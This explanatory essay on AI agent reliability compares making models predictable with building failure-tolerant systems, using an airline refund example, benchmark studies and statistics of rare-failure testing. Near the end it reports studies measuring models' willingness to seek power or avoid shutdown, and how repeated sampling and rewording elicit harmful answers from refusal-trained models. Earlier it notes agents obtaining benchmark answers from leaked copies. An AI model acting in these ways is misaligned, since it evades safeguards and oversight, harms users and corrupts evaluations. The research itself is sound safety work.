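# Making AI behaviour predictable or building systems that tolerate its failures

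## What is the disagreement about?

Most current AI products run on large language models, programs that learn their behaviour from very large amounts of text. Programmers do not specify a model's answers in advance, and it sometimes does something nobody expected. Engineers disagree about how to deal with this. Some try to make the model itself more consistent, more correct and easier to predict (the model-side approach). Others assume that the model will still fail sometimes, and design the rest of the system so that a failure does little harm (the system-side approach). The choice has become more pressing as companies turn models into agents, which can act through software tools as well as answer questions.

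Suppose an airline lets an AI agent handle refunds. The airline refunds its cheapest tickets only if the passenger cancels within 24 hours of booking or sends proof that a close relative has died. The agent reads the passenger's messages, looks up the booking and calls a payment tool. It gets most requests right, but occasionally a passenger who cancelled on the third day writes a long, unhappy message and the agent wrongly refunds $600. AI agents do make this kind of mistake. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on simulated airline customer service and found that wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation for every model.

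A model-side engineer would collect the cases that went wrong and train the model on them. She would reword each request in many ways and keep training until the answer stayed the same. She would also try to get the model to report low confidence when it is likely to be wrong, so that a clerk can take over. A system-side engineer would leave the model as it is but allow the agent only to propose refunds, not pay them. A short conventional program would block the payment if the customer cancelled more than 24 hours after booking. Bereavement claims would go to a clerk, and payments would go out a day later so that staff could still stop them.

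Either change could have saved the $600, but better training might also reduce wrongful refusals and bad advice, which the payment check does nothing about. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) discusses *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, in which the airline's chatbot gave a customer inaccurate information about bereavement fares. No limit on payments would have caught that error. However, the payment check works whatever caused the model's mistake, including causes nobody has thought of, and the airline can read the whole check in a minute.

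### Terms

The *model* is the trained component. The *system* is the model together with its tools, permissions, checks, operators and procedures. At the airline, the system includes the booking database, the payment tool and the clerks.

The terms for things going wrong come from dependable computing, the branch of engineering that deals with computers people have to rely on. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them. A *failure* is an event in which the service that reaches the user departs from correct service. An *error* is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A *fault* is the known or supposed cause of an error. In the refund case, the failure is the $600 arriving in the passenger's account. The error is the entry in the agent's working notes, made a few seconds earlier, that listed the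 booking as refundable. The fault may lie in training transcripts in which human clerks gave way to distressed customers, and it can stay dormant for months until a certain kind of message activates it. Nobody can point to a faulty line of code in a learned model, so engineers can often offer only a supposed cause.

Many errors never reach the user. System-side engineers try to stop errors from becoming failures, while model-side engineers want fewer faults in the first place. The definitions apply at every level, because each component is itself a system. When the model makes a wrong decision, the model has failed, and that failure is a fault for the airline's wider system to contain. Specifications can also be at fault. If the fare rules don't cover flights that the airline moved by nine hours, an agent that follows them exactly will still give some passengers the wrong service.

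*Determinism* means that the same input always gives the same output. It is easy to mistake for reliability, but a deterministic refund agent that wrongly granted a refund would do so again every time it received the same message. *Planning for Mistakes*, a chapter of the Carnegie Mellon textbook *Machine Learning in Production*, makes this point about machine-learned models generally.

*Predictability* is how well someone can say in advance what the model will do and when it will fail. An agent that words every refusal differently but always refuses on the third day is nondeterministic yet quite predictable. GitHub Next's *Agency is the New Resilience* makes a similar point: agents choose their own route to a goal, but on a broad enough view they are "not even all that unpredictable". This is little help to an airline, which loses money on the exceptions. Rabanser and colleagues use the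 word more narrowly, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence is a good guide to its success.

*Reliability*, finally, is continuity of correct service. Pan and colleagues add that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, stated operating conditions and evidence. The airline cannot call its agent 99% reliable until it has stated whether a wrongful refusal counts as a failure, which fares and languages the figure covers, and how many cases its staff checked. If it changes the prompt or the model, the old evidence may no longer apply.

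### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers faced a version of this problem in the 1950s, when computers ran on vacuum tubes that regularly malfunctioned. The mathematician John von Neumann (1952) asked in *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components* whether a machine could be more dependable than its parts. In these lectures, published in 1956, he treated error as "an essential part of the process" and accounted for it in the design.

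His simplest construction works by majority. Run three copies of a network on the same input and feed their outputs into one more part, which passes on whatever at least two of them agree on. Let η be the probability that any one copy is wrong, and let ε be the probability that the deciding part itself misfires. If the copies go wrong independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability 3η² − 2η³. The error rate of the whole arrangement is then

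η* = ε + (1 − 2ε)(3η² − 2η³)

With ε at 1% and η at 10%, the output error is about 3.7%. Repeating the step lowers it further, towards a floor of roughly 1.03%. But if ε is one sixth or more, repetition raises the error towards 50%.

The floor exists because the last part in the chain can always misfire. Von Neumann avoided this limit by sending every signal along a bundle of thousands of lines. The bundle counts as "yes" if at least 93% of its lines are on and as "no" if at most 7% are. Misfires in individual parts then hardly matter, provided that each part errs less than about 1.07% of the time. He calculated that a machine of 2,500 tubes, with parts that err 0.5% of the time, would need 14,000-fold duplication to run for eight hours between errors. He considered this impractical with the technology of the day. A bundle 25% larger would have made the machine 1,600 times more reliable.

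Both sides of the dispute can draw on this result. It proves that a system can be far more reliable than its components, as those who favour failure-tolerant systems hope. It also proves that redundancy helps only when the components are already fairly good, which is a reason to work on the model. The proof assumes that components fail independently and at a constant rate, and von Neumann himself called the constant rate unrealistic. A language model's mistakes depend heavily on what it is asked, so his figures don't carry over directly to a panel of voting models.

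By 2004 the field had a fuller list of remedies. Avižienis and colleagues sorted half a century of methods into four means to dependability:

| Means | Aim | At the airline |
|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keep faults from getting in | Cleaner training examples, clearer fare rules |
| Fault removal | Reduce the number and severity of faults | Test the agent on thousands of requests and retrain it on those it gets wrong |
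| Fault tolerance | Avoid failures although faults are present | The payment check, the one-day delay, the clerk |
| Fault forecasting | Estimate how many faults remain, how often they will act and what they will cost | An estimate of wrongful refunds per month |

The model-side approach consists mostly of prevention and removal, which Avižienis and colleagues together call "fault avoidance". The system-side approach is fault tolerance. Forecasting serves both, and predictability makes it easier. A more predictable model may contain just as many faults, but engineers can better foresee when they will take effect, which whoever designs the checks needs to know. This division is not quite exact, since clearer fare rules prevent faults without changing the model, and the payment check needs testing like any other program.

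### The two positions

In *Do not turn AI into software* (2026), the software architect Uwe Friedrichsen bluntly defends the system-side view. He thinks people confuse AI agents both with humans and with software, often at the same time. Confusing them with software leads people to expect, wrongly in his view, that AI can be made as reliable as software. Conventional software repeats itself exactly, and engineers can even prove a program correct, though they rarely do, but it requires total precision from its users. Language models accept vague, ambiguous requests and often interpret them well, and Friedrichsen argues that this strength has the same source as their unreliability. They are "never fully deterministic, reliable, or secure" because of how they work. If he is right, removing the unreliability would also remove the usefulness.

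In an earlier post, *It has never been about code*, Friedrichsen recommends choosing the tool by the task. A money transfer must run the same way every time, so software should handle it. A virtual fashion assistant has to cope with questions that nobody anticipated, and an occasional wrong answer is acceptable, so it suits AI. The refund agent does both kinds of task, and on this view the airline should have the model talk to the passenger and a program release the money.

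This argument is based on how the technology works, without measurements. It rules out certainty but leaves open how low the failure rate can go. An airline whose agent wrongly refunded one ticket in a million would not care that the agent was still nondeterministic. Friedrichsen also concedes that software with a mistake in it does the wrong thing "very reliably", so people always wanted more than exact repetition.

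Safety engineering supplies a different argument, which does not depend on any limit to what models can become. Christian Agrell, who heads AI research at DNV, a company that certifies ships and industrial installations, makes it in Digi.no's *Vi må bygge systemer som tåler at KI feiler* (2026) ("We must build systems that tolerate AI failing"). He writes that designers of safety-critical systems have always assumed that people and parts can fail, so they work out the consequences and put up barriers. An autonomous ship may misread its surroundings and steer towards a collision, so it needs independent monitoring, limits that the AI cannot override, or a person who can step in. Agrell adds that people can judge whether a particular use of a model is acceptable without explaining every calculation inside it. The article is an opinion piece and offers no data, but the practice it describes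 is long established.

The best-argued case for making models more predictable comes from Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, who recommend that agents be "designed and optimized for reliability, not just capability". They tested models released over two years and found that overall reliability improved only slightly, while accuracy rose much faster. Models became noticeably better at matching their confidence to their results and at following rules, but hardly more consistent from one run to the next. The group interprets this difference as a sign that developers had deliberately worked on the qualities that improved. This is an inference, since the tests did not examine training methods, but if it is correct, much of today's unreliability is due to neglect and will decrease if developers work on it.

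The group also draws on safety engineering, but takes a different lesson from it than Agrell does. Regulators of aircraft and nuclear plants ask for barriers, but they also ask for components that behave the same way every time and fail in known ways. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant to a human who reviews its work, but it may be unacceptable in unattended customer service, where nobody does. Relying on checks is also difficult because a wrong output is usually hard to detect directly. *Planning for Mistakes* concedes this while arguing for the system side, since anyone with an easy way to recognise the right answer might not have needed the model at all. The airline can check a 24-hour limit with one line of code, but it can't check so easily whether a scanned death certificate is genuine.

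Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes*, discuss both options. They argue that societies have had a very long time to learn how people go wrong. Human mistakes cluster at the edge of a person's knowledge, get worse with fatigue and often come with an admission of ignorance. Institutions have adapted, for example by rotating casino dealers and marking the limb before surgery. Language models, however, make mistakes at seemingly random points and with full confidence. An AI refund agent might sort out a five-leg itinerary and then grant a refund on a simple ticket that any trainee would have denied. One response is to engineer models whose mistakes are more like human ones, for instance by penalising unintelligible mistakes more heavily in training. The other is to build new ways of catching the mistakes that models make, such as asking the same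 question repeatedly in different words and combining the answers.

The first option is an unusual kind of work on the model, because it need not reduce the number of mistakes. It would make them easier to foresee, so that the old safeguards catch them. The essay dates from January 2025, and its remark about confidence is somewhat outdated, given the progress that Rabanser and colleagues measured. Its remark about randomness also needs care, because *Planning for Mistakes* advises that model mistakes are usually *not* random. The chapter's example is an obstacle detector for trains that is 99.99% accurate on average but misses wheelchair users every time. The two accounts are compatible if mistakes follow patterns that people cannot see, but they call for different remedies. Asking the refund agent twice helps if it errs at random, but if it gives way to one particular kind of story, it will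 produce the same wrong refund both times, and passengers will eventually find out which story works.

### Where effort and trust should go

Hardly anyone defends either approach alone. Agrell calls work on the model important but insufficient. The Princeton group wants its measurements to complement human oversight, isolated testing and monitoring. Pan and colleagues would specify an agent's work as carefully as a junior operator's and restrict its authority as if it were an untrusted account. Avižienis and colleagues explained why both approaches are needed long before language models existed. Prevention doesn't keep out every fault, removal misses some and can introduce new ones, and components bought from outside usually contain faults already. Systems therefore have to tolerate faults, but engineers have to build the tolerance mechanisms too, and those need the same scrutiny as everything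 else. An airline that rents its model from an AI company has the same problem as a buyer of outside components. It can test and constrain the model but has limited means of repairing it.

The dispute is about what to spend the next month working on, and what people should rely on when deciding whether a system is safe enough. Suppose the airline receives 10,000 requests a month that it should refuse, and the agent grants 1% of them. That is 100 wrongful refunds, or $60,000. Training that halves the rate saves $30,000. A payment check that stops 95 of the 100 saves $57,000, so the check should come first. Whether the training is then worth adding depends on which five refunds get past the check. If the training would also prevent half of those, the loss would fall from $3,000 to $1,500. If all five involve forged certificates that neither the check nor the retrained model can recognise, the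 training saves nothing more on refunds. It would then have to be justified by its effect on wrongful refusals and bad advice, which the payment check doesn't address.

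## How predictable are today's AI agents?

Whether the airline should retrain its refund agent or add another check depends on how the agent fails, including whether it makes the same mistake every time and whether it reports less confidence when it is wrong. The share of requests it gets right is little help in judging either, so Rabanser and colleagues measured them separately.

Four concerns recur in the safety standards the group drew on. A system should do the same thing under the same conditions (consistency) and keep working when conditions change (robustness). It should give warning when it is likely to fail (predictability, in the group's narrow sense), and its failures should do limited harm (safety).

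### The tests

The group tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks). GAIA has 165 questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service, and the agent succeeds only if the booking database ends up exactly as it should. The group used 26 of the 50 airline tasks because other researchers had found errors in the rest.

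Every agent attempted every task five times with the same instructions. Where possible, the group switched off the models' deliberate randomness in word choice, so the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding errors and server load. The agents then received the same tasks in sloppier wording, with typos and abbreviations ("latest census pls"). In another round, each tool call had a 20% chance of an artificial fault such as a timeout. In a further round, the tools returned data in a different format, for example 2:00 PM instead of 14:00:00. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. A separate model, GPT-4o, checked the transcripts for broken rules and graded how serious each violation was.

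Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, has the exact scores. The table gives the lowest and highest scores among the 15 agents, with each agent's score averaged over the two benchmarks. The best possible score is 1.

| Dimension | What the group measured | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Same outcome on all runs | 0.55 | 0.87 |
| | Same kinds of action | 0.77 | 0.90 |
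| | Same order of actions | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| | Similar cost and time | 0.68 | 0.81 |
| Robustness | Accuracy kept despite tool faults | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept despite new data formats | 0.82 | 1.00 |
| | Accuracy kept despite rewording | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 0.36 | 0.93 |
| | Higher confidence in successes than in failures | 0.54 | 0.75 |
| | Both together (Brier score) | 0.43 | 0.84 |
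| Safety | Share of tasks without a violation | 0.67 | 0.99 |
| | Mildness of the violations | 0.39 | 0.88 |

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability (measured by the Brier score). It excludes safety because an average could hide a rare disaster.

### How the consistency score works

If an agent succeeds on task *t* in a fraction *p*ₜ of its runs, its outcome consistency over *T* tasks is

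C = (1/T) Σ (2pₜ − 1)²

A task contributes 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Take two agents that both get 60% of their attempts right. The first succeeds every time on 60% of the tasks and never on the rest, so its consistency is 1. The second has a 60% chance on each task, so every task contributes only (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. The airline could let the first agent handle the kinds of request it gets right and send the others to clerks. It couldn't divide the work this way with the second agent, which is equally likely to fail on any request.

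Five runs give only a rough estimate of *p*. The second agent would sometimes get all five right by luck, and its measured consistency would average about 0.23. Even an agent that succeeded at random half the time would score about 0.2, so the lowest score in the table, 0.55, is worse than it looks. A statistical error in the group's first version of the formula gave a zero to every task without five identical outcomes. Outside readers spotted the error and the group corrected it, so the range of 30% to 75% in its original announcement no longer holds.

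### The results

Accuracy ranged from 17% to 80%, and the more accurate agents were not always the more reliable ones. An agent that solved 28% of the tasks scored 0.76 for overall reliability, while one that solved 53% scored 0.73. The least accurate agent had an outcome consistency of 0.80 because it failed regularly. Over the 24 months, reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. The type of task also makes a large difference. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists a consistency of 0.61 on one benchmark and 0.84 on the other.

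Small models were often at least as consistent as large ones. The group suggests that large models have more ways of solving a task and therefore vary more. Agents also tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, which makes their work harder to audit even when the result is right.

Most agents coped well with tool faults and new data formats, but the fault test was mild. A faulty call could recover on any of three retries, with chances of 30%, 50% and 70%, so only about 2% of all calls failed permanently. Agents coped less well with reworded prompts, especially on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues explain that an airline request leads to one of a few tool calls however the passenger phrases it, whereas an agent that misreads a GAIA question may run the wrong search.

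Calibration improved clearly in newer models, but a well-calibrated agent can still give no useful warning. An agent that is right 70% of the time and reports 70% confidence on every request is well calibrated, but a clerk can't tell from its confidence which requests to take over. The group therefore also measured how often a success had higher confidence than a failure. Chance gives 0.5, and the most accurate agent scored 0.54. On the airline tasks, most models' confidence was no better than chance at picking out the cases to hand over, so sending their low-confidence refunds to a clerk would have achieved very little. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better.

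Newer models also broke fewer rules, but the agent with the second-highest overall reliability still broke a rule on about 6% of tasks, and the average severity of these violations was slightly worse than "medium".

The study used only two benchmarks, which cover a narrow range of what agents do, and only 26 airline tasks. The group ran each benchmark with a single scaffold, the software that connects a model to its tools, and another scaffold might have produced different results. An AI judge can miss violations or flag ones that did not occur. The group also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a stray file or from online copies of the benchmark, and it blocked both for the final version. In *New Paper*, an essay about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the choice of metrics is partly subjective, although the group fixed the list before running any experiments.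 All 15 models are older than the current generation.

### Will better models be reliable anyway?

Reliability may need separate work for as long as models make mistakes, because two models with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as the two 60% agents do. A model that never made a mistake would be perfectly consistent and could safely be 100% confident about everything, so continued improvement might eventually make that work unnecessary. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but think it has no practical importance, because agents are far from perfect and researchers keep moving on to harder tasks.

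The objection is stronger than this reply makes it seem. An agent with accuracy *a* has an outcome consistency of at least (2a − 1)². That minimum rises from 0.36 at 80% accuracy to 0.92 at 98%, so a highly accurate agent must also be consistent, even if it still makes some mistakes.

Whether that is enough depends on the stakes. For autonomous work where mistakes are costly, Rabanser and colleagues estimate that unpredictability stops mattering between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. At those rates, an airline with 10,000 requests a month would see between ten failures a month and one every ten months. They doubt that agents built on language models are on course to reach this accuracy. A straight line through their early results would reach perfect reliability in three years, but they expect each tenfold reduction in unreliability to be as hard as the one before.

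*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 current models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The models answered in a single reply, without tools. The questions form 136 families of four near-identical versions, and each model answered every question six times. The main score is the chance that a model gets all 16 answers right when it tries each version in a family four times. One wrong answer among the 24 a model gives for a family lowers its score for that family from 1 to a third, because only 5 of the 15 ways to pick four runs out of six avoid the wrong one.

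The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% on the stricter score, which counts a question only if the model answers it correctly all 16 times. On that score, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra came first with 92.4% and Google's small Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite came last with 18.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on the stricter score.

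Part of this drop is arithmetic, since small error rates add up over 16 attempts. Otherwise, the results support the objection. Models that did better on single attempts almost always did better on the strict score too. GPT-5.6 Sol got 87.2% on single attempts and 54.2% on the strict score, while the later GPT-6.2 Sol got 97.3% and 86.9%. At least on simple questions, consistency has risen quickly along with capability, much faster than the Princeton results suggested it would. The remaining inconsistency still matters, because the best model falls short on about one family in 13 and an agent's task combines many such small steps.

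Individual human raters also made mistakes, getting 91% of the original versions right. They were not asked each question 16 times, so it is unclear whether a person would beat the best models on the strict score.

The percentages also don't measure how often an airline's own agent would fail. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model in an earlier panel had got wrong, so their test is harder than ordinary use. Zhao (2026) points out in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* that a test designed to expose faults doesn't measure how often users will run into them. Measuring that requires test cases in roughly the proportions users send them, and those proportions differ between users. The same agent could be reliable for an airline whose passengers type short messages but unreliable for one whose passengers photograph their documents.

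### Systematic and random errors

A model's errors can be systematic, meaning that it gets the same input wrong every time, or random, meaning that they come and go between runs. On average across the 18 models, Kelly and colleagues attribute about half of the shortfall on the strict score to questions that a model got wrong on all six runs, and the other half to questions that it got right on only some runs. Nearly all of GPT-6.2 Astra's remaining mistakes are systematic, since it answered 97.9% of questions correctly at least once in four tries and 97.5% on all four. The other leading models still make both kinds of error.

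The scores from Princeton allow a similar calculation for agents. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability *p*, its failure rate splits into two parts:

1 − p = (1 − p)² + p(1 − p)

The first part is systematic (statisticians call it squared bias) and the second is random variation. Outcome consistency equals 1 minus four times the average of this random part. The most accurate agent failed on 20% of attempts and had a consistency of 0.85, so random variation accounts for (1 − 0.85)/4, or about 4 of those 20 percentage points. Using five runs per task understates the random part somewhat, but even after correcting for that, it makes up no more than about a third of any of the 15 agents' failures. The random share is larger in Humanity's First Exam partly because a single slip in 16 attempts counts heavily there, and partly because many of the Princeton tasks were too hard for the agents.

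Systems can tolerate random errors more easily than systematic ones. If the airline's 100 wrongful refunds in 10,000 requests are random, so that every request carries the same 1% risk, running the agent three times on each request and taking the majority decision leaves about 3. If they are systematic, all 100 remain because the agent repeats the same mistakes on every run. Voting can even make errors more likely. When the agent gets a request wrong in five runs out of six, the majority of three runs is wrong 93% of the time.

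Engineers can at least reproduce systematic errors. They can then retrain the model on an error or write a rule against it, if they can tell which other requests it affects. Kelly and colleagues found that this is often difficult to tell. Across the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the question families with any mistakes had them in only one of four nearly identical versions. Different models often failed on the same version, however. In one family about spatial reasoning, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version. The models gave 78 wrong answers in 108 attempts at that version, and 11 on the other three versions combined.

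This is evidence that model mistakes follow patterns people cannot see, which would reconcile Schneier and Sanders with *Planning for Mistakes*. Human intuition about difficulty is also a poor guide to where models will fail. The kinds of question people found hardest tended to be the ones models answered most accurately, and models did no better on questions all four raters had solved than on those only three had.

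So a model-side engineer may fix the mistakes she has found and still miss similar ones. A system-side engineer has less need to find the pattern if he can check the result directly, as the airline can with its 24-hour rule.

The scanned death certificates that this rule cannot check are a particular problem because models are weakest at reading images. Visual mistakes made up 73% of the wrong answers in Humanity's First Exam. More reasoning before answering helped a great deal with text but little with images. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high improved the strict score of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from 55% to 98% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% on visual ones.

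## Can testing show that serious failures are rare enough?

If an agent fails on a fifth of its tasks, a few dozen trials are enough to find its weaknesses. Rare failures are much harder to test for. Suppose the airline's agent could misread one passenger's message and cancel the tickets of everyone on the flight. The airline might accept this once in 10 million requests, but not once in 10,000. It could run the agent on thousands of test requests without seeing the mistake, and would then have to work out how strongly that result suggests the mistake is rare enough.

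### The rule of three

Let *p* be the probability that the agent makes the mistake on any one request. If the requests are independent of one another, the chance of getting through *n* of them without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher p is, the smaller this chance, so a clean record makes high values of p implausible. By convention, statisticians draw the line where a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

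(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, n trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 3/n with 95% confidence. The airline can therefore claim a rate below 1% after 300 clean trials, and below 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n, so the airline would then need about 47,000 trials to support the second claim.

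Showing that a failure is ten times rarer takes ten times as many trials. To show that the agent cancels a whole flight less than once in 10 million requests, the airline would need 30 million trials without that failure. At 10,000 requests a month, it would take the airline 250 years to receive that many.

### One failure in a billion hours

The best-known target of this kind comes from civil aviation, where a system should cause less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the rule of three, demonstrating this would take 3 billion hours without a failure, which is about 340,000 years for one aircraft or 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying around the clock. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that the target is not excessive. Even if a system meets it, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about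 a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar result at NASA. They calculated how long it would take, on average, to see the first failure when testing a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing would take 1.14 million years with one machine and 114 years with 10,000, but test budgets rarely allow more than ten machines.

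Both papers consider a possible way round the problem, which is to repair each fault as it appears and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure rate fell from 98% per input after the first repair to under 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the required reliability after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because the faults that cause the most failures show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it achieves less. In their example, a command and control system, increasing the total testing time almost twelvefold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, and only another long run without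 failures can rule that out.

Another idea is to rely on the developer's record. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded in all of its *n* past projects, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give 92%, which is far too low to support a claim about one failure in a billion hours. By similar reasoning, they show that a system that has run for *t* hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another *t* hours, if the tester had no earlier reason to trust it. A tester can claim much more than the test supports only if they were nearly convinced beforehand.

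Aircraft certifiers' guidance on software prescribed good development practice but did not ask for a failure rate, because the drafters had found no method of estimating one that they trusted. Littlewood and Strigini object that good practice provides far less assurance than is needed. They conclude that even if a team built a sufficiently reliable system, they would not know they had succeeded until it had been in use for a very long time.

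Measurement can still be useful. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can put a number on software reliability in at least some meaningful cases, and that those who merely follow a standard may miss chances to reduce risk. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability… – 20 years on*, say that the limit on what testing can show depends on how much testing a project can do, and complain that readers had wrongly credited them with a fixed limit of one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. Cheap computers had meanwhile made very long simulated tests possible. The doubt is then whether the simulation is realistic and whether whoever checks the results can recognise a failure.

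### What counts as a trial for a language model

Butler and Finelli allowed one exception, for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. If a system receives one input a day and each takes a tenth of a second to test, testing to even their extreme target would take only 1.3 years. A refund agent comes close to this, because it handles a few hundred requests a day and engineers can run thousands of copies at once. If a trial costs five cents, 30,000 trials cost $1,500 and 30 million cost $1.5 million, which a large company could afford. It is harder to ensure that the trials are representative, independent and correctly marked, as the rule of three assumes.

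Trials are representative if they contain the same mixture of requests as real use. This mixture, called the operational profile, differs between users. Zhao illustrates its effect with figures from *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025), in which OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading test and 55.2% on another. A user whose tasks are nine-tenths of the first kind would see it succeed 87% of the time, and one with the opposite mixture 59%. A record without failures also depends on the mixture. If only messages from tour groups lead the agent to cancel a whole flight, 30 million trials without a tour group don't show how often this would happen at an airline that carries them.

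Trials may not be independent when testers generate requests in bulk. Suppose the airline takes 300 real messages and has a model write 100 versions of each. If all versions of a message succeed or fail together, the 30,000 trials provide only as much evidence as 300 independent ones, and the bound is 1% instead of 1 in 10,000. In practice less evidence is lost, because models often fail on one version of a question but not another, but testers can't calculate the right bound from the number of trials alone.

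Missed failures also weaken the evidence from testing. If an AI judge overlooks half of the failures, 30,000 trials with no reported failures support only what 15,000 correctly marked ones would. The airline can avoid this problem for cancelled flights by comparing the booking database before and after each trial, but it has no such check for bad advice.

An engineer who fixes a rare failure by changing the model may have to start counting again, because the old evidence may not apply to the new version. Zhao also wants claims to depend on the upper bound for the failure rate rather than the best estimate. In his invented example, a company will accept serious failures in up to 2.5% of customer-support conversations. The best estimate from testing is 1.8%, but the upper bound is 2.9%, so the evidence does not support accepting the system.

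### Forecasting from near misses

Counting failures discards information, because a request that almost led to a failure counts as a success. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses these near misses to forecast failures that testers have not yet seen.

They begin by estimating, for each test request, the probability *p* that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. One way is to run the same request hundreds of times and count. If the unwanted response is a particular string of words, it is quicker to calculate its probability from those that the model assigns to each successive word. They then convert p into a score,

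ψ = −ln(−ln p)

which rises with p and spreads out the very small probabilities. Next they rank the scores. In a test of 1,000 requests, about one request in 1,000 should reach the highest score, and about one in 100 the tenth highest. For a broad class of distributions, the mathematics of extreme values predicts that the top scores lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity. Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest scores and extend it to the number of requests they expect after release.

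Suppose the airline tests 1,000 requests. The riskiest makes the agent cancel the whole flight once in 1,000 runs, and the tenth riskiest once in 10,000. A line through these two points raises the score by 0.29 for every tenfold increase in the number of requests, which multiplies the logarithm of p by three quarters:

| Requests | log₁₀ p of the riskiest | Chance that it leads to a cancelled flight |
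|---|---|---|
| 100 | −4 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | −3 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 2% |

If the airline had run each of its 1,000 requests once, it would most likely have seen no failures. Using the rule of three, it could then have concluded only that the average failure rate was below 0.3%. According to the forecast, 100,000 requests will probably include one that causes the failure in about one in 50 runs.

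Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, tested the method on Claude models. They used 900 requests for dangerous information to forecast the highest probability that any one of 90,000 such requests would elicit it. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 86% of cases, and in 72% of cases over a wider range of test sizes. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test whether a model would choose to seek power or avoid being switched off. The forecast of the highest probability was wrong by 5 percentage points on average, and by 14 points when no test prompt had produced a probability above 50%.

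With a margin of a factor of ten, the airline's 2% might really be 0.2% or 20%, which is accurate enough to raise an alarm but hardly enough to certify a system. The line also rests on only ten points, so another sample of 1,000 requests could give a noticeably different forecast. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than a factor of 1,000, and they assumed that later requests would resemble the test requests and that nobody would adapt their requests to the model. If one message in 50,000 comes from a tour group, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, and the scores of ordinary messages may be no guide to how the model would handle one. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, found that on toxic messages from real users the forecasts were too low for all eleven models they tried, though they could train models so that such forecasts were more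 accurate.

The method also requires many runs of each request. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to reduce that number. The researchers alter the model's internal signals so that it misbehaves often, collect its answers, and weight each one by how likely the unaltered model is to give it, relative to the altered model. If the altered agent cancels the flight in half of its runs, and the unaltered agent is 5,000 times less likely to produce each of those transcripts, the unaltered agent's failure rate is about 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000. The researchers could estimate probabilities of this size from 500 answers, and generally needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than with ordinary sampling.

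They also showed that testing each request only once can miss many failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five small models that developers had trained to refuse them. When the models answered each request once, they complied with between 0.3% and 17% of the requests, depending on the model. When they answered each request 10,000 times, they complied at least once with between 18% and 99.5%. Harmless-looking changes in wording also had a large effect. One request drew a harmful answer from one of the models about once in 5,000 tries, but its worst rewording did so 45% of the time. Consistent refusals of one wording are therefore weak evidence that a model will refuse the others.

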